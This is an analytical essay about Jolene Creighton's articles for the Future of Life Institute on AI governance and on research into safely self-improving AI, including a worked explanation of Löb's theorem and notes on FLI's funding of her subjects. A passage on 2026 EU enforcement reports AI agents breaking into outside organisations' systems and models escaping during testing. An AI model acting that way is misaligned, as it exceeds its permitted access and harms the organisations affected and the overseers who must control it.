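# Jolene Creighton and the Future of Life Institute's public communication on AI risk

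## What Creighton did at the Future of Life Institute

Jolene Creighton is an American science journalist and media executive. In 2018 and 2019 she wrote articles on artificial intelligence for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. She has spent most of her career elsewhere. She taught writing and communication at the University of Southern Mississippi and co-founded the science site From Quarks to Quasars in 2012. In 2015 she left academia to become founding editor-in-chief of Futurism, a science and technology news site that had bought From Quarks to Quasars. In December 2020 Interesting Engineering, a similar site, announced her as its editor-in-chief and put the combined readership of her two earlier publications at 165 million. Creighton writes on her current home page that she runs From Quarks to Quasars, consults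 for science and technology companies, and leads communications for the National Speleological Society, a caving organisation.

FLI was founded in March 2014 by the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. All five sit on its board today, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page. It works mainly on AI, but also on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, by making research grants, holding conferences, lobbying governments and publishing for a general audience. An early mission statement, preserved in the Partnership on AI's *Future of Life Institute* entry, pairs "safeguarding life" with "developing optimistic visions of the future". In the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), a podcast in which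 the staff introduced themselves, Tegmark said the founders loved technology but thought it was about to give humanity the means to destroy itself. He said that stopping technology was hopeless, but that people could win a "wisdom race", in which the wisdom to manage technology grows faster than its power.

The terms "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) recur in FLI's writing and Creighton's. That podcast's introduction defines an existential risk as one that could lead to "the extinction or the permanent and drastic curtailing of the potential" of intelligent life from Earth. This includes disasters that people survive. Tegmark's example was a political leader who gets hold of AGI and imposes their will on everyone else, which would qualify if that rule never ended. AGI means AI that can handle a broad range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee,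 unlike a chess program, which can only play chess.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses the phrase "beneficial AI" for the aim that people develop AI safely and to the advantage of humanity. It was already using the phrase in 2015, when *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million for 37 research teams to work on "keeping AI robust and beneficial". The money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. A second competition in 2018 gave $2 million to ten teams for work that looked ahead to AGI. Creighton wrote for a series of articles that FLI ran about the research funded in the first round.

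### The articles that carry her name

FLI published Creighton's earliest known piece, *Governing AI* (2018), on 30 August 2018. It concerns an Oxford research programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI. Creighton's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018), an interview with the computer scientist André Platzer, followed on 13 December. In February 2019 she wrote about the collapse of the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Her interviews with the researcher Ramana Kumar on self-improving AI appeared in March, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI March 2019 Newsletter* (2019) covered that work. Her known output spans four subjects in about seven months. The missile treaty is unrelated to AI or the grants, which suggests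 that FLI used her as a general writer as well as for the series.

A byline on the Future of Life Institute's website doesn't show who commissioned or edited an article, or on what terms the writer worked, and it isn't always reliable evidence of who wrote it. The site attaches an author's name to nearly everything. Its *Author* archive for Kirsten Gronlund, a later colleague of Creighton's, lists 82 newsletters and 71 podcasts, but 82 newsletters would take almost seven years at one a month, and other people hosted the podcasts. The name may often record only who uploaded an item.

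Kumar's *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) is better evidence than the label for Creighton's authorship of her first article. Twelve days after the article appeared, the newsletter listed it among that month's highlights in AI safety research, with "By Jolene Creighton" under the title. That line was part of the newsletter's text, so it does not depend on how somebody later filled in a field on the website.

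In July 2016, when Creighton was running Futurism, FLI reposted a Futurism interview in its grants series. The interview was with Vincent Conitzer, a Duke University computer scientist who had an FLI grant to study whether machines could make moral judgments. *The Evolution of AI* (2016) credits only "a guest blogger", and nothing identifies that guest as Creighton. Still, the repost shows that her newsroom and FLI had dealt with each other two years before her first FLI byline, and that writers did not have to be on FLI's staff to appear in the series. The Conitzer interview and *Governing AI* both end with the same sentence about the grants and their donors.

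### Who ran FLI's communications

FLI's communications staff was small and changed during 2019. The table below draws on the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet for its January 2019 conference in Puerto Rico; Kumar's *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* (2019), a review of the year; Kumar's *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter* (2019); and what staff said about their own jobs in the podcast of 28 December 2019.

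| Work | August 2018 to March 2019 | October to December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Online outreach as a whole | Ariel Conn, Director of Media and Outreach | Conn on her way out by 1 November; Meia Chita-Tegmark concentrating on the website and outreach in December |
| Website | No source names a manager; Gronlund's name is on some items from 18 December 2018 | Kirsten Gronlund, Editorial Director |
| Newsletter | Revathi Kumar's name on the issues | Kumar's name on the issues; Gronlund says she writes it |
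| Main FLI podcast | Conn as host | Lucas Perry takes over from Conn; Gronlund helps with production and Ian Rusconi edits |
| AI Alignment Podcast | Perry, from its launch in April 2018 | Perry |
| Articles | Tucker Davey, "writer, editor, and researcher"; Creighton as a writer | Gronlund writes some and manages the rest; Davey moving to communication strategy |

The two claims about the newsletter are hard to reconcile. Kumar's name is on issues from at least August 2018, when Kumar's *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) went out, and again on Kumar's *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* (2020), dated 10 January 2020. But less than two weeks before that later issue, Gronlund told podcast listeners that writing the newsletter was part of her job. Perhaps Gronlund wrote the text and Kumar assembled and sent it, or perhaps the website's author field is misleading here too. Neither Kumar nor Gronlund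 mentions Creighton in connection with the newsletter.

Gronlund's account of her post is the only description of what an editorial director at FLI did. She ran the website, created new content, managed what others were making, helped to produce podcasts, commissioned or wrote long articles (one on gene drives had just come out) and looked after social media. Nine colleagues introduced themselves alongside her, and none described a job of that kind. The date she took the title is unknown. She was certainly working for FLI by October 2019, because that month's newsletter places her at United Nations meetings in New York. If the labels on the website are even roughly right, she was there much earlier, since her name is on a post from 18 December 2018, five days after Creighton's interview with Platzer, and on a series of profile pages from March 2019. The two women would then have overlapped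 at FLI for at least a few months, but this doesn't establish what title either of them held.

### The title of editorial director

No known document from Creighton's months at FLI calls her its editorial director, though some descriptions of her do. The closest support is a late 2020 press release from Interesting Engineering, which introduced her as a "Science Journalist and Editorial Director" with more than ten years in digital publishing but named no employer for the second role. Later in the same paragraph, the release listed FLI among the outlets that had published her work, along with Business Insider, NBC, the World Economic Forum and ScienceAlert. A hurried reader could easily connect the title with FLI, though there is no proof that the claim began that way.

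The list casts some doubt on the claim that Creighton directed FLI's editorial work. A company presenting its new editor-in-chief has every reason to mention such a role at a well-known institute, but this one gave FLI the same billing as a local newspaper, the Hattiesburg American. On the other hand, the release is short and promotional, and "Editorial Director" presumably referred to something. It could describe her years at Futurism in general terms, or a job between Futurism and Interesting Engineering that the company did not identify.

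An older profile supports the same conclusion as the list. In October 2018, about six weeks after *Governing AI* appeared, Creighton was a guest on the Finding Genius Podcast. The programme's write-up calls her Futurism's founding editor-in-chief, describes her work there in the present tense and doesn't mention FLI. If she still had a full-time job at Futurism that autumn, she was almost certainly writing for FLI on the side. The write-up also has her saying that the "worst case scenarios" of technology's detractors are typically absurd and have little or no chance of coming true. That would be an odd view for the editorial head of an organisation founded out of concern about such scenarios. But the remark is a paraphrase and concerns technology in general, and people keep using titles like "founding editor-in-chief" after they have left.

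Creighton is missing from the list of staff activities in FLI's August 2018 newsletter and from the longer list in its review of 2018, where Kumar described the year's work of seven named people. This is weak evidence that she was not on the staff. Davey is also missing from both lists, although FLI's conference booklet listed him as a writer, editor and researcher for the institute in the same month as the review. Kumar is missing too. The lists cover talks, panels and trips to the UN, and leave out staff who worked on writing instead.

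The conference booklet has the same weakness, since an employee can miss a conference. Its alphabetical biographies go straight from Conn to Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, so Creighton was not among the listed participants in Puerto Rico. The entry for Conn is more telling. By the Future of Life Institute's description, she oversaw all online outreach and communication in January 2019. An editorial director at the time would probably have worked under her. That arrangement is possible, but it means that even on the most generous reading of the evidence, Creighton would not have been in charge of FLI's public communication.

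Creighton is also missing from the Future of Life Institute's *Past volunteers* page, but this is very weak evidence. It at most makes it less likely that she worked unpaid, and the page does not cover former employees or freelancers. The absence of FLI from her home page is similarly weak evidence, because the page does not name Futurism or Interesting Engineering either, and she refers readers to LinkedIn for her full résumé.

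That leaves three possibilities. She may have been a freelance writer, which fits Interesting Engineering's listing of FLI, the October 2018 profile and FLI's earlier use of outside work in the same series. She may have been a staff writer for some of the time. The October profile is evidence against this for her first article but not for the later ones, and three pieces of work between December and March, one of them on nuclear weapons, suggest a regular arrangement slightly more than a single commission would. Or she may have been editorial director before Gronlund. Nothing rules this out, since no source states when Gronlund's tenure began or whether anyone held the post before her. But if Creighton did hold the title, FLI omitted it from both newsletters where it would most naturally have appeared, and her next employer gave the title without naming the institute.

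Freelance work is the most likely of these roles. A staff job is notably less likely, and the directorship much less likely. A dated FLI staff page from late 2018 or early 2019, a contract, or a plain statement from Creighton or Conn could change this order. For now, the evidence supports calling her a "writer for FLI", but not crediting her with the newsletters, podcasts and unsigned web pages that FLI put out in the same months.

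## The 2018 article on governing AI

Creighton begins *Governing AI* by listing fields, from finance to the arts, that artificial intelligence is "set to disrupt". She writes that governments and policy experts have started to realise they must plan for advanced AI now, to limit the risks and make sure that humanity benefits. FLI's early mission statement also mentioned risk and benefit in the same sentence. She calls the policy landscape "promising" and gives two examples from 2017. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI, and an ethics commission at Germany's transport ministry wrote guidelines for automated driving. She adds that companies have begun to develop policies too, without naming any.

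A minister and some driving guidelines are not much to base optimism on. Creighton doesn't mention stronger evidence from FLI itself, where Jessica Cussins, an AI policy specialist, was mapping national AI strategies for the institute's website. By the end of that month the map covered 27 countries and six international initiatives, as Cussins explained in *Artificial Intelligence*, an FLI podcast episode on governance.

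Creighton identifies a problem with these national efforts, which had not yet grown into an international framework. She proposes research as a remedy, particularly the work of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, founded in 2015 under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Most of the article concerns the centre's main research programme, the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which studied how governments and companies shape the development of AI and left the technical problem of building safe systems to others. Creighton says Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe ran the programme jointly, though two podcast hosts who interviewed Dafoe introduced him simply as its director.

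In its 2015 grant round, the Future of Life Institute recommended $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre, more than a fifth of that round's money. The article mentions the grants in its closing line, so the connection isn't hidden, but Creighton never says that the centre received one. She quotes only Bostrom, Dafoe and Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher and doctoral candidate at Oxford. She ends by calling for significant investment in AI strategy research, so she is recommending a field on the word of people who worked in it, for an organisation that had paid for some of it. The recommendation may still be right, but nobody in the article doubts that the research is worthwhile or thinks advanced AI is too remote to plan for, and the article reads more like a profile of a grantee than independent journalism.

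### How she used her sources

Creighton took Dafoe's views from an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems. Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018) has the full transcript, so readers can check what she changed.

Dafoe divided his field into three parts. The "technical landscape" covers trends in AI, the political and strategic properties of advanced systems and the difficulty of making them safe. "AI politics" covers what happens when companies, governments and the public each pursue their own interests. He introduced "AI governance" by asking, "If we're able to coordinate and cooperate, what should we cooperate to build?" Creighton's summary describes this part as the study of "positive visions of a future in which humanity coordinates", which leaves out the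 possibility that humanity won't coordinate. Her account of AI politics is less optimistic than Dafoe's, because he wanted its study to help people both reduce the worst risks and seize opportunities, and she mentions only the risks.

Her handling of forecasts is a more serious simplification. She cites Dafoe's remark that nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion (a rapid, runaway growth in machines' abilities), so there are no past cases to guide predictions. She concludes that "the lack of projections is precisely why" people must invest in the research. But Dafoe went on to give Wiblin some projections, from a survey he and his colleagues had done of researchers who published at two leading AI conferences. On average, those researchers put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at about 10% within ten years and 30% within 25. Dafoe warned that experts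 at building AI may not be experts at forecasting it, but he thought these numbers were high enough to take seriously. He also compared policy to an investment portfolio, in which some effort should go to any large risk that nobody can confidently rule out.

His case for acting early therefore rests on a rough estimate of timing. Hers is weaker because it rests on having no estimate. Not knowing when something will happen is a reason to prepare only if there is some reason to think it may happen, since many imaginary technologies also have no timetable.

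The article also contains almost no account of what could go wrong. Creighton refers to "threats" and "risks" without describing one, then closes with Bostrom's line that superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face". The interview she was using had concrete examples, and Dafoe stressed that they needed no advance on the AI of the day:

- Automation could cause mass unemployment and greater inequality.
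- A few companies could dominate AI services, because each new user supplies data that improves the product. Countries might then turn to protectionism to build up champions of their own.
- Governments could track whole populations, and could use autonomous weapons against protesters whom human soldiers would refuse to shoot.
- Better sensors could reveal the submarines and mobile missiles that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate, which would make a first strike more tempting.

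Without anything like this, a reader new to the subject learns that AI governance is extremely important but not much about why. Creighton is just as vague about the benefits of AI, listing medicine and education among the fields it will disrupt without saying what good it might do in either.

The strongest parts of the article come from Leung, whom Creighton seems to have interviewed herself. Leung described research on China's AI strategy, which had already produced a report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, in March 2018. She also described work on how companies and governments might cooperate, on technology races, and on where the world's AI talent and hardware are. She said frankly that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term" to offer governments, and that long-term AI governance remained a neglected field.

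Creighton follows this with reassurance from Dafoe, who expected "a much more substantial research community" in two years. She calls the interview recent, and it came out in May 2018. But Dafoe referred in it to current AI as "2017 AI", so he probably made the prediction some months earlier, and part of the two years had already passed when Creighton's article appeared.

Creighton reports only one of Leung's views on companies, that they must be included in planning because they were the only prominent actors that had announced an ambition to build AGI. Leung soon made a much bolder argument in a talk published as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019). She claimed that states were poorly equipped to lead at first, because technology moves faster than legislation, governments lack expertise and the problems extend beyond any one country's jurisdiction. AI companies, she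 argued, had the expertise and already worked across borders. They also had a selfish reason to behave well, since bad behaviour would bring costly regulation and drive away customers and staff. She gave the example of DNA synthesis firms, which voluntarily screened orders for malicious uses before the United States made it policy. Leung accepted that companies could not pass laws or police themselves adequately. Her position on who should hold power over AI was still contestable, and Creighton's article does not mention the dispute.

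### The podcast published a day later

FLI's podcast episode with Dafoe and Cussins covers many of the same topics as Creighton's article. Metacast's *AI* (2018), a listing of the episode, dates it to 31 August, the day after the article, but the evidence suggests that she did not write the article to accompany it.

Creighton never mentions the episode, and she takes Dafoe's words from the 80,000 Hours interview. The Future of Life Institute's page for the episode lists ten items of further reading, and her article isn't one of them. In the August newsletter, Kumar put the episode under podcasts and the article under AI safety research, with no link between the two. The episode also covers Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), whose first full version is dated 27 August. A companion article would surely have mentioned the agenda, and Creighton's does not. She apparently didn't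 have the recording either. In it, Cussins remarked that President Trump had signed the annual US defence act "last week", and he signed it on 13 August, so FLI probably had new comments from Dafoe more than a week before it published her article.

The article and the podcast are better read as separate treatments of one subject, and it is unclear whether FLI meant to release them together. The 44-minute podcast is fuller and has arguments that Creighton's article needed. She asserts that governance must reach beyond national borders. Dafoe explained why, using the economic idea of an externality, an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. He said that if a town's use of AI affects only that town, the town should make its own rules, because different places can then try different approaches and learn from each other. Effects that cross a border require countries to agree.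 Dafoe thought that most effects of AI were of this kind, and that they were the hardest to manage, because agreement is difficult, mistakes are more serious and there is less room for trial and error.

Dafoe then described the problem of a race. When companies or countries believe they will lose something important by coming second, they have a reason to give up whatever slows them down, including privacy and safety testing. They might all prefer a slower pace, but none wants to slow down alone. Dafoe called this the most important issue to work on over the coming decades. Creighton's article mentions it only in a list of Leung's other projects.

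Cussins also gave examples of international cooperation that complicate the article's claim about borders. Twenty-five European countries had signed a declaration on AI, and the G7 had agreed on a "common vision" for it. Neither was binding, so Creighton was right that no real framework existed. But governments had made more progress than her two examples suggest.

### Governance and regulation

In the same episode, Ariel Conn, the host, said that talk of governance or policy makes people worry about regulation. Dafoe replied that regulation is "a very small subset" of governance, which also includes social norms, public opinion and the habits of institutions. He considered regulation essential in some cases but easy to get wrong, because rules for a fast-moving technology may be outdated by the time they apply. Cussins was more relaxed, saying, "I don't think we should be scared of regulation."

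Creighton's article doesn't define governance, and its title no longer describes the subject as regulation. When Kumar sent out the newsletter on 11 September 2018, the subtitle was *An Inside Look at the Quest to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. It now ends *the Quest to Ensure AI Benefits Humanity*, although the web address still refers to regulating AI. According to a note under the text, the new title reflects "the fact that this is not about regulating AI". The revised article still contains misprints, including "Defoe" for Dafoe in one place.

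The note is accurate about the article. Creighton does not discuss regulation, apart from the German driving guidelines, which she calls "regulatory". The note is less accurate about the centre she was writing about. Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), FLI's profile of its grantee, includes the original project summary, in which the applicants warned about "unregulated and unconstrained development" and proposed to test "policy and regulatory approaches" before anyone built the technology. The profile page now carries Creighton's article, under its new title, directly below that summary. The article's own page now has a link below the text to an FLI post from October 2025 about public support for regulating or prohibiting superhuman AI.

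### The same claims in 2026

Creighton's statement that no governance framework extended beyond national boundaries is out of date, at least in Europe. The European Union's AI Act applies in all 27 member states, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require a company to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Article 2 of the Act extends its rules to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever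 the company is based. The Act is still the law of a single bloc, however, and falls short of the global strategy that Bostrom's centre hoped to shape.

Leung's admission that researchers had no firm recommendations for governments is also out of date. A company that knowingly builds a model in the most advanced class must now tell the European Commission, and must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks". The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* adds that most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice for doing so. This combines the two approaches that Leung later contrasted, since companies examine their own models and a public authority checks the results.

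The Commission has already threatened to use its powers. On 11 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A month later the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape while a company is still testing them. Dafoe's warning about rules that lag behind the technology applies fairly well here, but so does the objection to Leung's later argument, because the companies themselves ran the tests that went wrong.

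## The 2019 interviews on self-improving AI

In March 2019, Creighton wrote two articles about one form of the technical problem of building safe AI systems, which *Governing AI* had left aside. The articles drew on interviews with Ramana Kumar, who worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. (He is not Revathi Kumar, whose name is on FLI's newsletters.) An AI system that can redesign itself needs some way to establish that the new version will be safe before switching to it. Kumar had worked on the mathematics of this problem since at least 2015.

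### The case for studying self-improvement

Creighton's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (2019), dated 19 March, begins with the limits of the AI of the day. AlphaGo was a champion at Go but could do essentially nothing else. AlphaZero had mastered Go, chess and shogi, but couldn't carry its skill over to other kinds of problem. AGI could do so, and might help to relieve hunger and poverty. Kumar's argument about self-improvement then runs as follows:

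1. A system improves at its task during ordinary training, but it can't change its own basic design. People have to give it new code and a new training algorithm. Kumar reserves "true self-improvement" for a system that could redesign itself.
2. Such a system might reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in ability also makes it better at finding the next one. Other routes include faster hardware, gradual research progress and copying a human brain in software.
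3. An AGI that people built by another route could still go on to improve itself, so the safety problem would remain.
4. Forbidding self-improvement is not the solution Kumar wants. Allowing only "safe" changes, such as memory upgrades, doesn't help much either, because anyone who understood self-improvement well enough to block one dangerous kind of change could probably solve the whole problem.
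5. Researchers therefore need a parent system that they can trust to reason correctly about a successor too capable for them to check directly.

Kumar said the recursive route needs only two "mostly uncontroversial assumptions": that highly competent agents are possible, and that a series of local improvements can lead to them. The second is open to dispute, because a search that moves by small improvements can get stuck at a design that no small change makes better. Creighton goes further than Kumar when she writes that the process will "quickly lead to an exponential growth" in the system's intelligence. Neither assumption is about speed, and progress would slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last. She also calls recursive self-improvement "an innate characteristic of AGI", whereas Kumar said only that it would be possible.

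Creighton could have tested the claim about speed against her own earlier work, but she doesn't bring it up with Kumar. In July 2018 she had interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist, for *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018). Selman studied how far and how fast AI could advance beyond human level. He used computational complexity theory, the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, that number seems to grow so quickly that a much faster machine can handle only slightly larger cases.

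She also does not ask why self-improvement could not be forbidden. Kumar's objection to partial restrictions has some force, because any program an AI system writes could turn out to be another AI. But *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a successor think but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which makes the problem of trust easier to handle. Some researchers reject work on self-improving AI altogether. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the online publication Foom that current research on recursive self-improvement was "unconscionable". FLI later aired this view in a podcast episode with a segment titled "Against self-improving AI".

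### A system reasoning about its own reasoning

Creighton's *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (21 March 2019) starts by separating safety from ethics. According to Kumar, much of the technical problem is to build an agent that reliably does something, whatever it is, and keeps doing it as it becomes more capable. Creighton then describes self-improvement as a relation between a "parent" agent and the "child" it turns into. The parent has to show that the child's reasoning is good, but the child may reason in much the same way, in which case the parent is vouching for its own reasoning.

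Creighton traces the difficulty to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which "no sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency". She presents the sentence as Kumar's explanation, but it matches the technical abstract of his research proposal to FLI almost word for word. She leaves out the abstract's additional clause that an inconsistent system could prove any action "safe". Without it, a newcomer can't see why consistency matters for safety.

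A closely related result, which Creighton never mentions, describes the parent's difficulty more exactly. The logician Martin Löb published it in 1955. Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed inside T, that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

**If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.**

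T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a system can't trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer".

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then derive each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the definition of ψ.
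2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), because T can prove line 1 and knows that its proofs can be combined.
3. □ψ → □□ψ, because T can check its own proofs.
4. □ψ → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □ψ, because T has just proved ψ.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which φ is a contradiction. The statement □φ → φ then means "T is consistent", and if T proved that, it would also prove the contradiction. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists rely on, become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way.

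In an invented example, a parent program, A, controls the gates of a dam. It acts only when T proves that the action is safe, meaning that the water will stay below the top of the wall. A is deciding whether to hand over control to its child, B, a faster program that uses the same T and the same rule. A can't predict what B will do, because B will find proofs that A has not.

Take any action *b*, such as opening a gate halfway. By reading B's code, A can prove:

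B does *b* → □Safe(*b*)

To approve B, it needs to prove:

B does *b* → Safe(*b*)

The missing step is □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*). By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only for actions it can already prove safe. If T could prove it for every action, T would also prove that keeping all the gates shut in a flood is safe, and its proofs would be worthless. So A can't approve B by this argument, even though B follows the same rule as A.

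A could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, if T can prove that system sound. But that successor's own replacement would need a still weaker system, and after enough replacements the dam would have a very poor controller.

Creighton's summary, that an AI system can't use its reasoning to tell whether its reasoning is good, is too strong. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about all of its own proofs at once, but it doesn't rule out partial checks or estimates that fall short of proof.

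### What Kumar's team built

Kumar's approach to the problem was a technique called model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar set out the groundwork in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015). They used HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof in higher-order logic (HOL), to build a copy of the logic inside itself. Earlier work had shown that anything provable in the inner copy is true under every consistent way of interpreting it. Fallenstein and Kumar constructed an interpretation in which inner statements have the same meaning as outer ones. Any statement proved in the inner copy is therefore true in that interpretation, and so true in the outer logic as well.

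This gives the outer logic the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" that program A lacked, but the construction has to assume a "large cardinal", an infinity so large that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. The inner copy can't reuse the assumption, so the construction can justify trust only once. Model polymorphism extends the method to a series of replacements by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. Roughly, each replacement uses up one level, and a system proves its actions safe without specifying how many levels are left, so that its successors can do the same.

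Creighton explains that the system proves an action safe for an arbitrary number of later steps and keeps that number abstract. But she doesn't mention the large cardinals, so her readers don't learn that the method gets around Gödel's theorem by making stronger assumptions. She also doesn't explain Botworld, the simulated world the team had chosen for its agents.

Her article leaves the outcome unclear. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, announced in its post *New paper* that Kumar and Fallenstein would next build toy agents that reasoned with model polymorphism. A little over three years later, Kumar told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what the proof and a prototype agent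 would take. Evidently it had finished neither. Creighton describes this as "several strides forward", but saying plainly that the project had fallen short would have taught readers more about how hard the problem is.

Kumar is the only person whose views on the subject appear in either article, and Creighton puts no objection to him, although his own earlier work contains one. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, slides for a conference on beneficial AI, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) conceded that proofs about AI were "premature" because nobody could yet specify what an AI system should do, though they thought formal methods could still help in one area. This qualifies the claim that researchers can work on safety without settling what it means, since they can't prove a system safe without defining what they are proving.

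*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different objection, that an agent's proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities and are no more reliable than statistical estimates. In the dam example, a proof that the water will stay below the top of the wall is only as reliable as the rainfall model it uses.

Creighton ends with a useful suggestion from Kumar that logical inductors, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, might offer a way out. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also turn to probability in *Understanding Trust*. They note that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no incentive to modify itself. They acknowledge that one result depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are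 good, and they think such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

The articles explain well why the problem matters. The picture of parent and child is easy to follow, and Creighton reports Kumar's admission that there was "quite a lot of conceptual confusion" in the field. They explain much less well why the problem is hard, because they give no example in which the reasoning goes wrong.

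### Self-improvement since 2019

Creighton's statements about current AI are now out of date. She wrote that no existing system could do much beyond the task its designers had in mind. A single model can now write software, prove theorems, translate and hold a conversation. The claim that fundamental changes need a person to supply new code also no longer describes how the work is done. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reports that the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, used internal figures in May 2026 to argue that AI was already speeding up the development of AI.

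This is not quite what Kumar meant by true self-improvement, as long as people still decide what to train and when. His worry about successors has held up better than Creighton's examples. *When AI Builds Itself* treats speed as the "boring risk" and argues that errors passing through the loop are the more interesting danger, which is close to the problem of an AI that misjudges its successor.

### Grants and articles about grant holders

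Ramana Kumar held a $36,750 grant from FLI (Future of Life Institute, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*). He was then a PhD student at Cambridge (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, 2016). The grant was part of FLI's first round, which it announced on 1 July 2015 (Revathi Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). FLI planned to fund projects for up to three years and expected most to start by September 2015, so his funding had probably run out before Creighton's articles appeared.

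The project summary proposed a toy model of agents that reason about their own modifications, and Creighton describes this work. She never mentions the grant, and neither did the Future of Life Institute (FLI) when it sent both articles to newsletter subscribers. She introduces Kumar only as a DeepMind researcher, so a reader would naturally assume that DeepMind had paid for the project. The build instructions for the project's code, *hol-reflection*, do credit FLI and give a grant number.

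Selman, Thomas Dietterich and André Platzer also held grants from that round, and Creighton interviewed all three. The table also includes Nick Bostrom, whose centre was the subject of *Governing AI*. The last column shows whether the text of the interview or article now ends with a note about FLI's grants.

| Grant holder | Sum FLI recommended | Creighton's article | Grant note |
|---|---|---|---|
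| Bart Selman, Cornell | $24,950 | 27 July 2018 | Yes |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | 30 August 2018 | Yes |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | September 2018 | Yes |
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | 13 December 2018 | No |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | 19 and 21 March 2019 | No |

The Selman interview predates *Governing AI* by a month, which makes it Creighton's earliest known article for FLI. The Dietterich interview is harder to attribute because its text is now part of Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016). But the interview mentions a conference in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI September, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists it as "By Jolene Creighton". With these two, she has seven known articles for FLI, and six of them are about people or centres that it funded. The five grants to them totalled nearly $2 million,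 more than a quarter of the round.

Creighton also used material from the grant holders' proposals. She writes that the software available to Kumar lacks "sufficient support for self-referential reasoning". This account closely follows his 2015 project summary, but she presents it as current in 2019. In the Selman interview, the passage beginning "A key question is whether these advances" follows the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023), a page about Selman's grant. The researchers may have pasted old text into written answers, or Creighton may have worked from FLI's files. In either case, the applicants had written the text to persuade FLI to fund their research, and FLI then published it as journalism about that research.

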